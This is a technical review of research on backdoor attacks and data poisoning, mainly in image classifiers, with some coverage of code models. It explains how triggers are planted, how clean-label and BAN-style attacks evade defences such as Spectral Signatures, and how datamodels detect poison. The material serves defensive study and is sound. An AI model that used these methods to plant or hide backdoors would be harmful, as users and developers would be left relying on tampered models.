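# Madry Lab's research on backdoor attacks, data poisoning and datamodels

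## Backdoor attacks and the search for outliers, 2017 to 2021

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to a few training examples so that the model learns to associate it with an answer the attacker has chosen. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. Developers often collect training data from sources they cannot vet, so an attacker may not need access to the model itself. Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began working on the problem in 2018. The group at first treated the altered examples as statistical outliers that a defender could find and delete. By 2023 it was arguing that a trigger is a feature of the data like any other, and it had built a different detector using datamodels,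 which are formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the attack with photographs of animals. The attacker adds a small red square to a few training images and changes their labels to "dog", the class the attacker has chosen. The trained classifier still recognises a photograph of a horse, but it labels the same photograph "dog" when the red square is added. The poison share, written q, is the fraction of training examples that the attacker has altered. Altering 75 of 50,000 images, a q of 0.15%, is enough to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier.

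The attacker needs the trigger to work. The model must also behave as usual without it, because a developer who saw accuracy drop would discard the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) achieved both aims with a road-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a sticker, and whose accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. In that paper's scenario, a dishonest contractor trained the network. Mądry's group assumes a weaker attacker, who knows how the developer will train the model but can only alter the data. The first aim is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger.

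Older research on data poisoning mostly studied cruder attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. This damage shows up on any held-out test set, whereas a backdoor doesn't change the test score. It is also hard to inflict on a large network, which can memorise the bad examples and still do well on the rest.

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack because it gives the altered images a false label. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. Nearly all early attacks were dirty-label, as were those researchers first used to test defences.

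### Spectral Signatures

Robust statistics deals with contaminated data. In its standard problem, most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution, an adversary picks the rest, and the statistician tries to estimate that distribution anyway. A poisoned training set presents a similar problem, but the methods need the clean data to have a known structure, often close to a bell curve, and raw photographs vary far too much for that. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried robust statistics on pixels and found no usable signal.

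The signal appeared inside the trained network. A classifier turns each image into a latent representation, a vector of internal activations, before it settles on a class. For a plane with a false "bird" label, the trigger is the best available evidence for the label, so training amplifies whatever activations respond to the trigger. The poisoned images then drift away from the real birds. Their method exploits this drift:

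1. Train a network on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Record the latent representation of every training image at one of the later layers, and group these vectors by class label.
3. Within each class, subtract the class average from every vector.
4. Find the top singular vector of the centred vectors, which is the direction along which they spread out most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, ((r − m) · v)², where r is the image's vector, m the class average and v the top singular vector.
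6. Delete the top scorers, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have planted.
7. Train a fresh network on what remains.

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so they delete images from every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, each class loses 375, and most of the deleted images are harmless. The defender also has to guess in advance how many images are poisoned.

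Why should the direction of greatest spread point at the poison? Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let σ² be a ceiling on the variance of the clean group and of the poisoned group, in any direction, and let q for the moment mean the poison share within the one affected class. The method separates the two groups if

(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6σ² / q.

Here, "separates" means that some threshold on the projection has less than a fraction q of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction q of the poisoned examples short of it.

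For q = 0.05 the right-hand side is 120σ², so the means must lie about 11σ apart. Pooling the two groups adds variance along the line joining their means, equal to q(1 − q) times the squared distance, or 5.7σ² here. Before pooling, neither group had variance above σ² in any direction, so the top singular vector of the pooled data must point roughly along that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then shows that the two groups mostly separate along this vector.

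With q = 0.01 the requirement rises to 600σ², or a distance of more than 24σ. The requirement scales with 1/q, so a smaller attack has to stand out more before the guarantee covers it. This scaling matters more than the factor of 6, which Tran and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. The method may well work where the condition fails.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. In each pair they took images from one class, added a trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L, with random colour and position) and filed them under the other class. They added either 250 or 500 such images, 5% or 10% of the target class, which is roughly 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Then they measured how often 1,000 triggered test images landed in the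 attacker's class, before and after the clean-up. These are the results for four of the pairs:

| Attacker's class | Poisoned images added | Success before removal | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Same test, network trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
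| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs in the paper's main table, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and just over 93% across all sixteen. Poisoned images survived mainly in runs where the trigger had initially worked least well, and none survived in runs where it had fooled the network more than 95% of the time. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a trigger that the network relies on heavily also leaves a strong trace.

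### Harmless subgroups

The condition holds for any small group whose mean lies far from the rest of its class, whether or not an attacker put it there, and ordinary classes may well contain such groups. Two of the four NeurIPS referees for *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) raised this problem. One pointed out that a class called "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats, and that the method assumes an unpoisoned class has no such subgroups. After reading the reply from Tran and colleagues, this referee still complained that they had not checked whether harmless outliers would trick the algorithm, and rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold. Both referees also asked what an attacker who knew about the defence would do.

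The published paper includes a test with subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added triggered cars to it. The method found all the triggered cars in all eight runs. When they instead labeled triggered pets as "automobile", it missed at most six.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for a related defence, which splits each class's last-layer activations into two clusters and checks whether one of them is poison. The researchers merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and still identified the poison almost perfectly. Their explanation is that a network trained to give these digits the same label doesn't have to learn the differences between them, but does have to learn what separates them from the images the attacker imported.

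This answers half of the objection reasonably well, since it suggests that a mixed class will not hide a fairly large batch of poison. It does not address the other half, that a harmless minority might be deleted instead of the poison, because cats are not a minority among "pets". The objection resembles the argument Mądry's own group made five years later.

When an attack uses few poisoned images, ordinary variation in the data can hide them from Spectral Signatures. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) reran the defence on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, it cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, success barely changed, from 89% to 88%. With 125, success rose from 63% to 83%, because the defence removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in.

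SPECTRE attributes the failure to the clean data. Real images of a class vary much more along some directions than others, and the poisoned images often differ from them along a direction of low variation, which the top singular vector does not capture. SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean examples with methods that tolerate contamination, rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, and then looks for outliers. In these three tests, it reduced attack success to 0.1% or less.

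Spectral Signatures is still used, and has spread from image models to models that read and write program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found that the usual settings were suboptimal in two thirds of the attack scenarios they tried. In one scenario, the attack still succeeded every time after the standard clean-up, but only 4.29% of the time after a better-tuned one. A real defender couldn't compare settings this way, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger, as the researchers did.

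In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on images and found that simple patches and blended patterns still leave large traces in latent representations. Clean-label attacks, and attacks designed to make poisoned and clean representations harder to separate, tend to leave smaller traces. Some of these smaller traces were partly due to the attacks barely working, so the comparison slightly overstates their stealth.

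### Attacks with correct labels

Mądry's group built its own clean-label backdoor in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). To show how easily a person can catch a dirty-label attack, they first trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images. They then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Many of these were obviously mislabelled, and a person needs to see only a few such images, for example a truck labelled "bird", to discover the attack.

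Turner and colleagues tried the obvious fix of putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the attacker's class, so that every label is true, but the attack failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A picture of a bird labeled "bird" is easy to classify from the bird, so learning the trigger as well adds almost nothing, and the network mostly doesn't learn it.

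The attack worked again when the altered images were harder for a network to recognise but a person would still agree with their labels. The trigger was then easier for the network to learn from than the object in the image. With 75 altered images, 1.5% of the class, one version of the attack succeeded more than half the time on half of the classes. The simple correct-label attack had no effect with fewer than 300. Overall test accuracy did not fall unless the attacker altered the entire class.

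Turner and colleagues also checked the explanation by tracking the network's error on the altered images during training, with and without the trigger. The error was no higher than on ordinary images when the trigger was present, but stayed high to the end when it was removed. The network had therefore learned to rely on the trigger and had never properly learned the images themselves.

Mislabelling had been the one clue that a person could check by eye, and this attack removes it. A filter may still flag an altered image as odd, but a reviewer would see a slightly strange bird labelled "bird" and have no reason to delete it. The researchers judged for themselves that the labels looked right and did not test this with independent raters. The altered images can still leave a statistical trace. When Hayase and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures against one version of this attack, it caught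 all 250 altered images in the larger test but only one of 125 in the smaller test.

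## The 2023 argument that a trigger is a feature like any other

Spectral Signatures and its successors assume that poisoned images differ statistically from clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues questioned this assumption. Robust statistics requires clean data with a known structure, and nobody has described such a structure for photographs. Without one, they argued, a defender cannot tell a trigger from the features already in a data set. A cat's ears and a red square are both patterns that recur in some images and help a model predict the label.

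They supported the claim with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify pictures from other classes as cats when they added a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. Yet every training label was correct, and a real photograph could plausibly show a cat in a hat.

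The other demonstration used unaltered training data. Most pictures in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. When Khaddaj and colleagues pasted a small yellow circle onto pictures from other classes, the model reliably classified them as "tennis ball". They also cite a 2019 finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images from other classes makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

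The paper argues this from examples and does not prove it. Its theorems concern its detector, and it never defines "indistinguishable" formally. Still, the examples suggest a general argument. A detector that uses only the training set must give the same answer for identical training sets. If an attacker can create a training set by editing that an honest photographer could also have collected, no such detector can be right in both cases. It is less clear how often attackers can do this. The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, and identical red squares rarely appear in hundreds of photographs by accident. The argument therefore rules out a detector that catches every trigger without assumptions, but a detector for a particular kind of trigger may still work.

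### Undetectable backdoors in cryptography

Cryptographers use a stricter notion of undetectability, and they apply it to models instead of training examples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from one trained honestly.

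One of their constructions works on any model, but only against a user who can query the model but not inspect it. Another works even if the user sees every weight and all the training data, though it covers only certain simple networks. In the second, the company trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses, so a search for poisoned examples would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could meet their standard, and cite Spectral Signatures as the reason. Their proof therefore does not support the claim about hats and tennis balls.

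Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks and strengthened the guarantee. Their tampered and honest models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range. Unlike the earlier one, this backdoor gives the trainer, for any input, a distant input that produces almost the same output.

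### Natural backdoors

The tennis ball is one of many such cases. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models that nobody had poisoned for natural counterparts to 20 published types of planted backdoor. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model, and most of the 20 types had a counterpart. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent almost 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" could flip the result for 90% of the test reviews. Existing scanners, built to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65 natural ones. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the data sets.

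This supports the view that planted and natural triggers behave alike once a model is trained. It is weaker evidence about finding triggers in training data. Tao and colleagues searched for their triggers in already trained models, and a patch found that way may not appear in any training image, so it is not clear that deleting training examples would remove it.

A defender might still separate planted from natural backdoors by looking inside the model. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried this in *EX-RAY* (2021) because natural backdoors were causing false alarms. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection contest run by the US research agency IARPA, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

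Their method, EX-RAY, starts with a trigger reconstructed by another scanner that makes the model classify images of one class as another. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations separate the two classes, meaning that swapping these activations between the classes also swaps the model's predictions. It then does the same for images of the first class with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger is made of ordinary differences between the classes, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. One such trigger was a small patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, which made a clean model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures. EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors.

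This does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because EX-RAY relies on more than the training set. It needs some trusted images of every class, and it assumes that a planted trigger differs from whatever normally separates the two classes. EX-RAY would probably flag the hat, since hats don't normally separate cats from dogs, but it might miss a trigger that exaggerates a real feature of the target class.

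### Assumptions behind earlier defences

If no defence can work without an assumption, every existing defence must rely on one, even if its designers didn't state it. Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds of assumption and described how each can fail.

Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in latent representations. An attacker who knows this can try to prevent the separation. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that cuts the trigger image into 16 pieces and applies only half of them, chosen at random, when poisoning the training data. The full trigger appears only at test time. They also found that the plain BadNets trigger is not prominent in latent representations, so a leading detector can miss it. This seems to conflict with the large traces that Tajalli and colleagues measured for simple patches,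 though the result may depend on how the traces are measured.

Other defences make assumptions about how the trigger looks, often that it is small. The hat breaks this assumption, and a defender who allows for larger triggers gets more false alarms. The planted polygons in one set of TrojAI models covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let a scanner search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it could raise more than 400 false alarms on the 552 clean models.

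A third approach assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, made this precise. Let ε(S) be the expected error on a set S after training on a random fraction of S, and let ε(S|T) be the error on S after training on the same fraction of S and T combined. T is incompatible with S if

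ε(S) ≤ ε(S|T),

which means that adding T to the pool does not improve performance on S. Suppose a data set consists of two groups, and no part of either group helps with any part of the other. Jin and colleagues prove that the subset which generalises best to itself, or the smallest such subset if several tie, then lies entirely within one group.

Finding that subset exactly would take far too long, so they approximate it:

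1. Train a model on a random sample of the data.
2. Rank all the examples by how well the model fits them, and keep the best.
3. Repeat with samples from the kept examples, keeping fewer each time, until a small cluster remains.
4. Set this cluster aside and start again on the rest.
5. Train one model on each cluster and let it vote for every cluster on which it is right more than half the time, with votes weighted by cluster size.
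6. Keep the clusters that win a majority.

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker altered less than half of the training set, so the vote favours the clean data. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, the defence cut attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios.

Clean-label attacks can break the assumption that poisoned data is incompatible with clean data. A model still learns something about birds from a picture of a bird with a trigger and the label "bird", so the picture is compatible with the clean data. When Khaddaj and colleagues ran this defence in eight tests of their own, attack success fell below 1% in six. It was 10% and 26% in the other two, which were the clean-label attacks that added a trigger to otherwise unaltered images.

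Certified defences make the fourth kind of assumption, which is about the clean data. They guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. A typical one splits the training set among many models and takes a vote, so that each altered example can influence only one model. This works if a model can classify accurately using only features that occur in more examples than the poison does. Real data sets don't seem to allow this, because many useful features occur in only a few examples. The guarantees therefore cover only small attacks unless the defender accepts a less accurate model.

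### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker could not break without making the attack less successful. They define a feature as any yes-or-no function φ of an input, such as whether an image contains cat ears. The feature's support is the set of training examples for which the value is yes. A trigger is then a feature whose support includes all the poisoned examples.

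To measure a feature's effect, they use the margin, which is the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. For a poisoned example, the labelled class is the one the attacker gave it. The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature, taken over models whose training sets contain exactly k examples with the feature but not the example being tested. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

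s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each additional training photograph of the breed helps the model a lot in classifying other photographs of it, while grass is a weak feature because one more photograph containing it helps little.

They illustrated the definition by adding a red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, and giving them all the same label. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. For each image, they took the models that had not been trained on it, grouped them by the number of red-square images in their training data, and averaged the margins within each group. The margin on red-square images rose steadily with this number, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images and rarely fewer than 215 or more than 285, so the experiment measures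 the slope only near the middle of the range.

The strongest-feature assumption refers to this same part of the curve. Let p be the size of the trigger's support, and let the subset fraction α be the share of the training set that each model sees, here one half. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0 and every other feature φ with a support of size p,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp).

"Every other feature" includes any other yes-or-no function, so every set of p training images is the support of some feature. If one poisoned image in the trigger's support is replaced with a clean one, the resulting set supports a feature almost as strong as the trigger. The gap δ must therefore be small unless one restricts what counts as a feature. Khaddaj and colleagues say in a footnote that one would want to do this in practice.

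They justify the assumption by pointing to the attack's success. Without poisoned examples, the model should do badly on triggered inputs, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high. The average gain per poisoned example is (g(p) − g(0))/p, and the strength must be at least that large somewhere between 0 and p. But the strength may not be large at αp. If the model has fully learned the trigger from fewer examples, adding another has no effect, which happened in one of their eight tests. The calculation also doesn't compare the trigger with any other feature.

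### Objections to the strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues defend that comparison separately. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a detector to flag the weaker trigger first.

This answer is reasonable for a defender who worries about any pattern that could fool the model, but much less convincing for one who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, and photographs of a rare breed are harmless and useful. An attacker's trigger only has to work, so it may be weaker than a natural feature like this. A detector that deletes the photographs and leaves the trigger in place makes the model worse without stopping the attack.

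Hassan Mahmood raised this possibility when he presented the paper by Khaddaj and colleagues to a graduate seminar at Northeastern University, suggesting that an attacker could evade detection by using the second-strongest feature. He also objected that the method assumes an attack and that the paper does not test it on clean data. This matters because even an unpoisoned data set has a strongest feature.

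Other researchers define a backdoor by its origin. Jin and colleagues require that the trigger have no effect on a model trained only on the clean examples. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, likewise write that a trigger that already works on a clean classifier "is not a backdoor". By that standard, the tennis ball isn't a backdoor either. The definition matches what most people mean by tampering, but a defender can't apply it directly because that requires the clean data.

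Some evidence suggests that planted triggers do stand out. For text classifiers, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) reports that triggers correlate with their target labels far more than benign features do, enough to filter out suspicious examples. However, correlation with a label is not the same as s(k), and the published attacks it studied were not designed to imitate a benign feature.

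Theoretical work from 2026 casts some doubt on the link between strength and success. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, use "strength" for the size of the pattern added to the training data, not for s(k). They keep the trigger used at test time fixed, as when an attacker can only put a small sticker on a road sign. In their simplest model, the classifier's sensitivity to the trigger is approximately

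At / (B + Ct²),

where t is the size of the training pattern and A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison share. Sensitivity rises until t = √(B/C) and then falls, because a very large pattern makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that they stop influencing the model much. An image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same rise and fall.

The 2023 definition tests a trigger at the size the attacker planted. In Flynn and colleagues' model, the response at that size is t times the expression above and keeps rising towards A/C. A very large pattern could therefore look powerful by the 2023 measure but still be a poor choice for an attacker with a small sticker. The claim that a stronger feature makes a better trigger seems to hold only when the training and test patterns match.

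Seddik and Seddik study how large a pattern the attacker needs as the poison share q shrinks. If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, the required size grows as q^(−1/2). If the network learns its features, as modern networks do, the size grows only as q^(−1/4), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a pattern about three times larger instead of ten times. Small attacks can therefore succeed with fairly small patterns, though neither theory compares these patterns with natural features. That comparison requires estimating s(k) for features that nobody has identified in advance.

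## Datamodels and the detection algorithm built on them, 2022 to 2023

Khaddaj and colleagues could measure the red square's strength directly because they knew which images carried it. A defender does not know this and cannot repeat the measurement for every set of images that might share a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore estimated strength using datamodels, which Mądry's group had introduced a year earlier. A datamodel predicts a model's output on one input from the list of examples the model was trained on, without using the contents of those examples. With a datamodel for every training image, a defender can estimate the strength of any feature by arithmetic, including features nobody has thought of.

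### How datamodels work

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the whole training process as a black box. A subset of the training set goes in, and the margin on one chosen image x comes out. They approximated the box with a much simpler function:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the training set.
2. Train a network from scratch on this subset and record its margin on x.
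3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training examples were present.

The formula is

predicted margin on x = θ₀ + θ₁b₁ + θ₂b₂ + … + θₙbₙ,

where n is the number of training examples and bᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The weight θᵢ estimates how much including example i raises the margin on x. Ilyas and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

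(average squared error of the predicted margins) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θₙ|).

The second term is a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant examples to exactly zero. It matters because each datamodel has 50,000 weights and the recorded margins are noisy. Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks made worse predictions than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

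The lab predicted margins because recording only whether each answer was right or wrong gives too little information. For over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the networks it trained were either all right or all wrong.

For its main CIFAR-10 experiments, the lab trained 300,000 networks with α = 0.5. Each network gives a margin for every image, so the lab used the same networks to fit datamodels for all 10,000 test images and all 50,000 training images. For each training image, it used only the networks that had not trained on that image. The datamodel therefore describes how other images affect the image's margin, and leaves out how well a network can memorise it.

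### Evidence that the predictions hold

Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels on new random subsets. They trained 100 networks on each subset, averaged the margins to remove the randomness of training, and compared the averages with the datamodels' predictions. The correlation was above 0.99. Pooling many test images raises this figure somewhat, because an easy image has a high margin on almost any subset. But the relationship also looked linear for the individual images they plotted.

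Random halves of a data set all resemble one another, so predicting the effect of removing specific images is a harder test of a datamodel. For each of a sample of test images, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in several ways, and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96.

They also used the weights to find out how few images a prediction depends on. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make networks misclassify the image. (Another passage of the paper gives 250 or fewer.) They estimated this from 300 test images, and retraining confirmed it for over 90% of them once they had added a 20% safety margin. Removing 40 images for each prediction was enough to flip a fifth of the predictions, while the best rival method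 for choosing the images needed over 600. Giving the chosen images a false label worked even better than removing them, and 35 false labels for each prediction were enough to flip half.

The choice of α affects which relationships a datamodel can detect. For example, a training set may contain hundreds of photographs similar to one of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains most of them, every network classifies the plane correctly with nearly the same margin, so no single training image gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, which reveals its effect. A larger α suits unusual images that depend on only a few others. As with the plane, a datamodel at α = 0.5 will barely detect a trigger that networks learn completely from half of the poisoned images.

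Nobody has explained why a linear formula works so well for a process as complicated as training a deep network. Ilyas and colleagues write that they have very little justification for it and list it as an open question.

### Reading a feature's strength from the weights

The datamodels of all n training images, placed side by side, form the datamodel matrix, W. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of image i in the datamodel for image j, which is roughly how much image i helps a network with image j.

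Suppose that p of the n images share a feature. A random subset of αn images contains αp of them on average. The feature's strength, as Khaddaj and colleagues define it, is the gain in margin when the subset contains one more. Since the size of the subset is fixed, one more image with the feature means one fewer without it. Each image with the feature becomes more likely to be in the subset by 1/p, and each of the others becomes less likely by 1/(n − p). In a linear formula, the average margin on image j then changes by

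(average weight on j of images with the feature) − (average weight on j of images without it).

Averaging this difference over all the images j that have the feature gives an estimate of the feature's strength. This is the content of their Lemma 1, which also limits the error of the estimate. It relies on a datamodel accuracy assumption: for every image, the mean squared difference between the datamodel's prediction and the true average margin, taken over random subsets, is at most some number ε. The estimated strength is then within

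C · √ε · n^(1/4)

of the true strength, where C is a constant that depends on α.

The factor n^(1/4) appears because the assumption limits the error over all subsets, while the feature's strength depends only on subsets with a particular number of its images. If 750 of 50,000 images are poisoned, only about 3% of random halves contain exactly 375 of them. The datamodel could make nearly all its errors on that 3%, and the lemma allows for this worst case at any value of p.

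Khaddaj and colleagues checked the estimate against strengths measured directly, as they had done for the red square. The two had a strong linear correlation for poisoned images. There was no noticeable correlation for clean images, which is unsurprising because the trigger has almost no effect on them. Both sets of numbers came from training networks on random subsets of the same data, so the comparison tests the linear approximation more than the definition of strength.

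### The search for the strongest feature

A defender can now look for the trigger without knowing what it looks like. Let v be a list of n zeros and ones that marks a candidate set of p images, and let

h(v) = v/p − (1 − v)/(n − p).

This gives every image in the set a value of 1/p and every other image a value of −1/(n − p). The quantity h(v)ᵀWv is then p times the estimated strength of whatever feature the set's images share. Under the strongest-feature assumption, the set with the highest h(v)ᵀWv should be the poisoned one.

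In a small example with six images, images 5 and 6 are poisoned and each has a weight of 4 on the other. Images 1 and 2 are clean but similar, and each has a weight of 1 on the other. All other weights are 0. With p = 2, the objective is half the total weight that the chosen images have on each other, minus a quarter of the total weight that the remaining four have on them:

| Candidate set | Weight from inside the set | Weight from outside the set | Objective |
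|---|---|---|---|
| {5, 6} | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 8/2 − 0 = 4 |
| {1, 2} | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 2/2 − 0 = 1 |
| {1, 5} | 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 − 5/4 = −1.25 |

The poisoned pair has the highest score. The pair {1, 5} scores below 0, which is what a pair of unrelated images would get, because images 1 and 5 each depend on an image outside the pair.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that this is a form of the maximum-sum submatrix problem. Up to a constant factor, the objective is the sum of the weights in the chosen images' rows and columns of W, minus the share of weight expected from p images picked at random. In their test attacks, the weights between poisoned images were generally larger than those from poisoned to clean images or between clean images, so the poisoned rows and columns should form a block of unusually large weights.

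Finding the heaviest block exactly is impractical. There are about 10^1689 ways to choose 750 images from 50,000, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Khaddaj and colleagues simplified the problem, but a commercial solver, Gurobi, still needed several days for a single instance. The defender also doesn't know p.

They settled for an approximate search based on a 1970 method for dividing networks into parts:

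1. Pick a candidate size k.
2. Start from a random set of k images.
3. Consider every possible swap of one image in the set for one outside it, and make the swap that raises the objective most.
4. Repeat step 3 until no swap helps, then record the set.
5. Do this from 1,000 random starting sets for each of ten sizes: 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 5,120.

A single run can stop before it finds the best pair. In the six-image example, a search that starts at {1, 5} swaps image 1 for image 6 and finds the poisoned pair, {5, 6}. A search that starts at {1, 2} stops immediately because swapping any one image lowers the objective, even though {5, 6} is four times better. Of the 15 possible starting pairs, nine lead to {5, 6} and five to {1, 2}. A search that starts at the remaining pair, {3, 4}, stays there.

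Khaddaj and colleagues therefore combine all 10,000 recorded sets instead of trusting the best one. The score of image i is

sᵢ = Σₖ (1/k) × (number of recorded sets of size k that contain image i).

In effect, each recorded set splits one point equally among its members. If the six-image search runs once from each starting pair, images 5 and 6 score 4.5 each, images 1 and 2 score 2.5 each, and images 3 and 4 score 0.5 each. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest.

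Combining sizes means that the defender does not have to guess p exactly. If there are 750 poisoned images, a search for 640 may find most of them, and a search for 1,280 may find them all along with some clean images. However, the weighting could give high scores to a small group of clean images that strongly support one another, such as near-duplicates, because an image gets 0.1 points for appearing in a set of ten but only about 0.0002 for appearing in a set of 5,120. When Ilyas and colleagues looked at the largest weights for CIFAR-10 test images, they found many near-duplicates among the training images, and most annotators judged that about 10% of the test images showed the same scene as a training image.

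### What the guarantee requires

Lemma 2 states that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap, and the datamodels are accurate enough, the poisoned set is the only set that maximises the objective. Let δ again be the gap between the trigger's strength and that of its strongest rival. The proof works if

δ > 2 · C · √ε · n^(1/4).

The factor of 2 allows for errors that make the trigger look weaker and the rival look stronger. The condition printed in the paper has an extra factor of p on the right because the proof defines the gap as a sum over p images, while the assumption defines it as an average. If δ is read as an average, the printed condition is p times stricter than necessary.

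The lemma applies only to the exact maximum for the correct p, not to the approximate search. Khaddaj and colleagues also don't work out how accurate the datamodels would have to be. The calculation below is not theirs, but it uses only their formulas and a few simplifying assumptions.

The difficulty is that the poisoned set has to beat near-copies of itself, since any set of p images counts as a feature's support. Suppose that all poisoned images have the same weight on each other and that all other weights are zero. Replacing one poisoned image with a clean one removes 2(p − 1) of the p(p − 1) weights inside the set, a fraction of 2/p. If the trigger's strength is s, the gap δ can be no larger than about 2s/p, and the condition becomes

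√ε < s / (C · p · n^(1/4)).

For n = 50,000, n^(1/4) is about 15. With p = 750 (a poison share q of 1.5%), the product p · n^(1/4) is about 11,200. C is close to 1 here, so the datamodels' typical error would have to be about 11,000 times smaller than the effect of adding a single poisoned image. That effect was around 0.005 units of margin in the attack of this size that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, so the typical error would have to be below 0.0000005.

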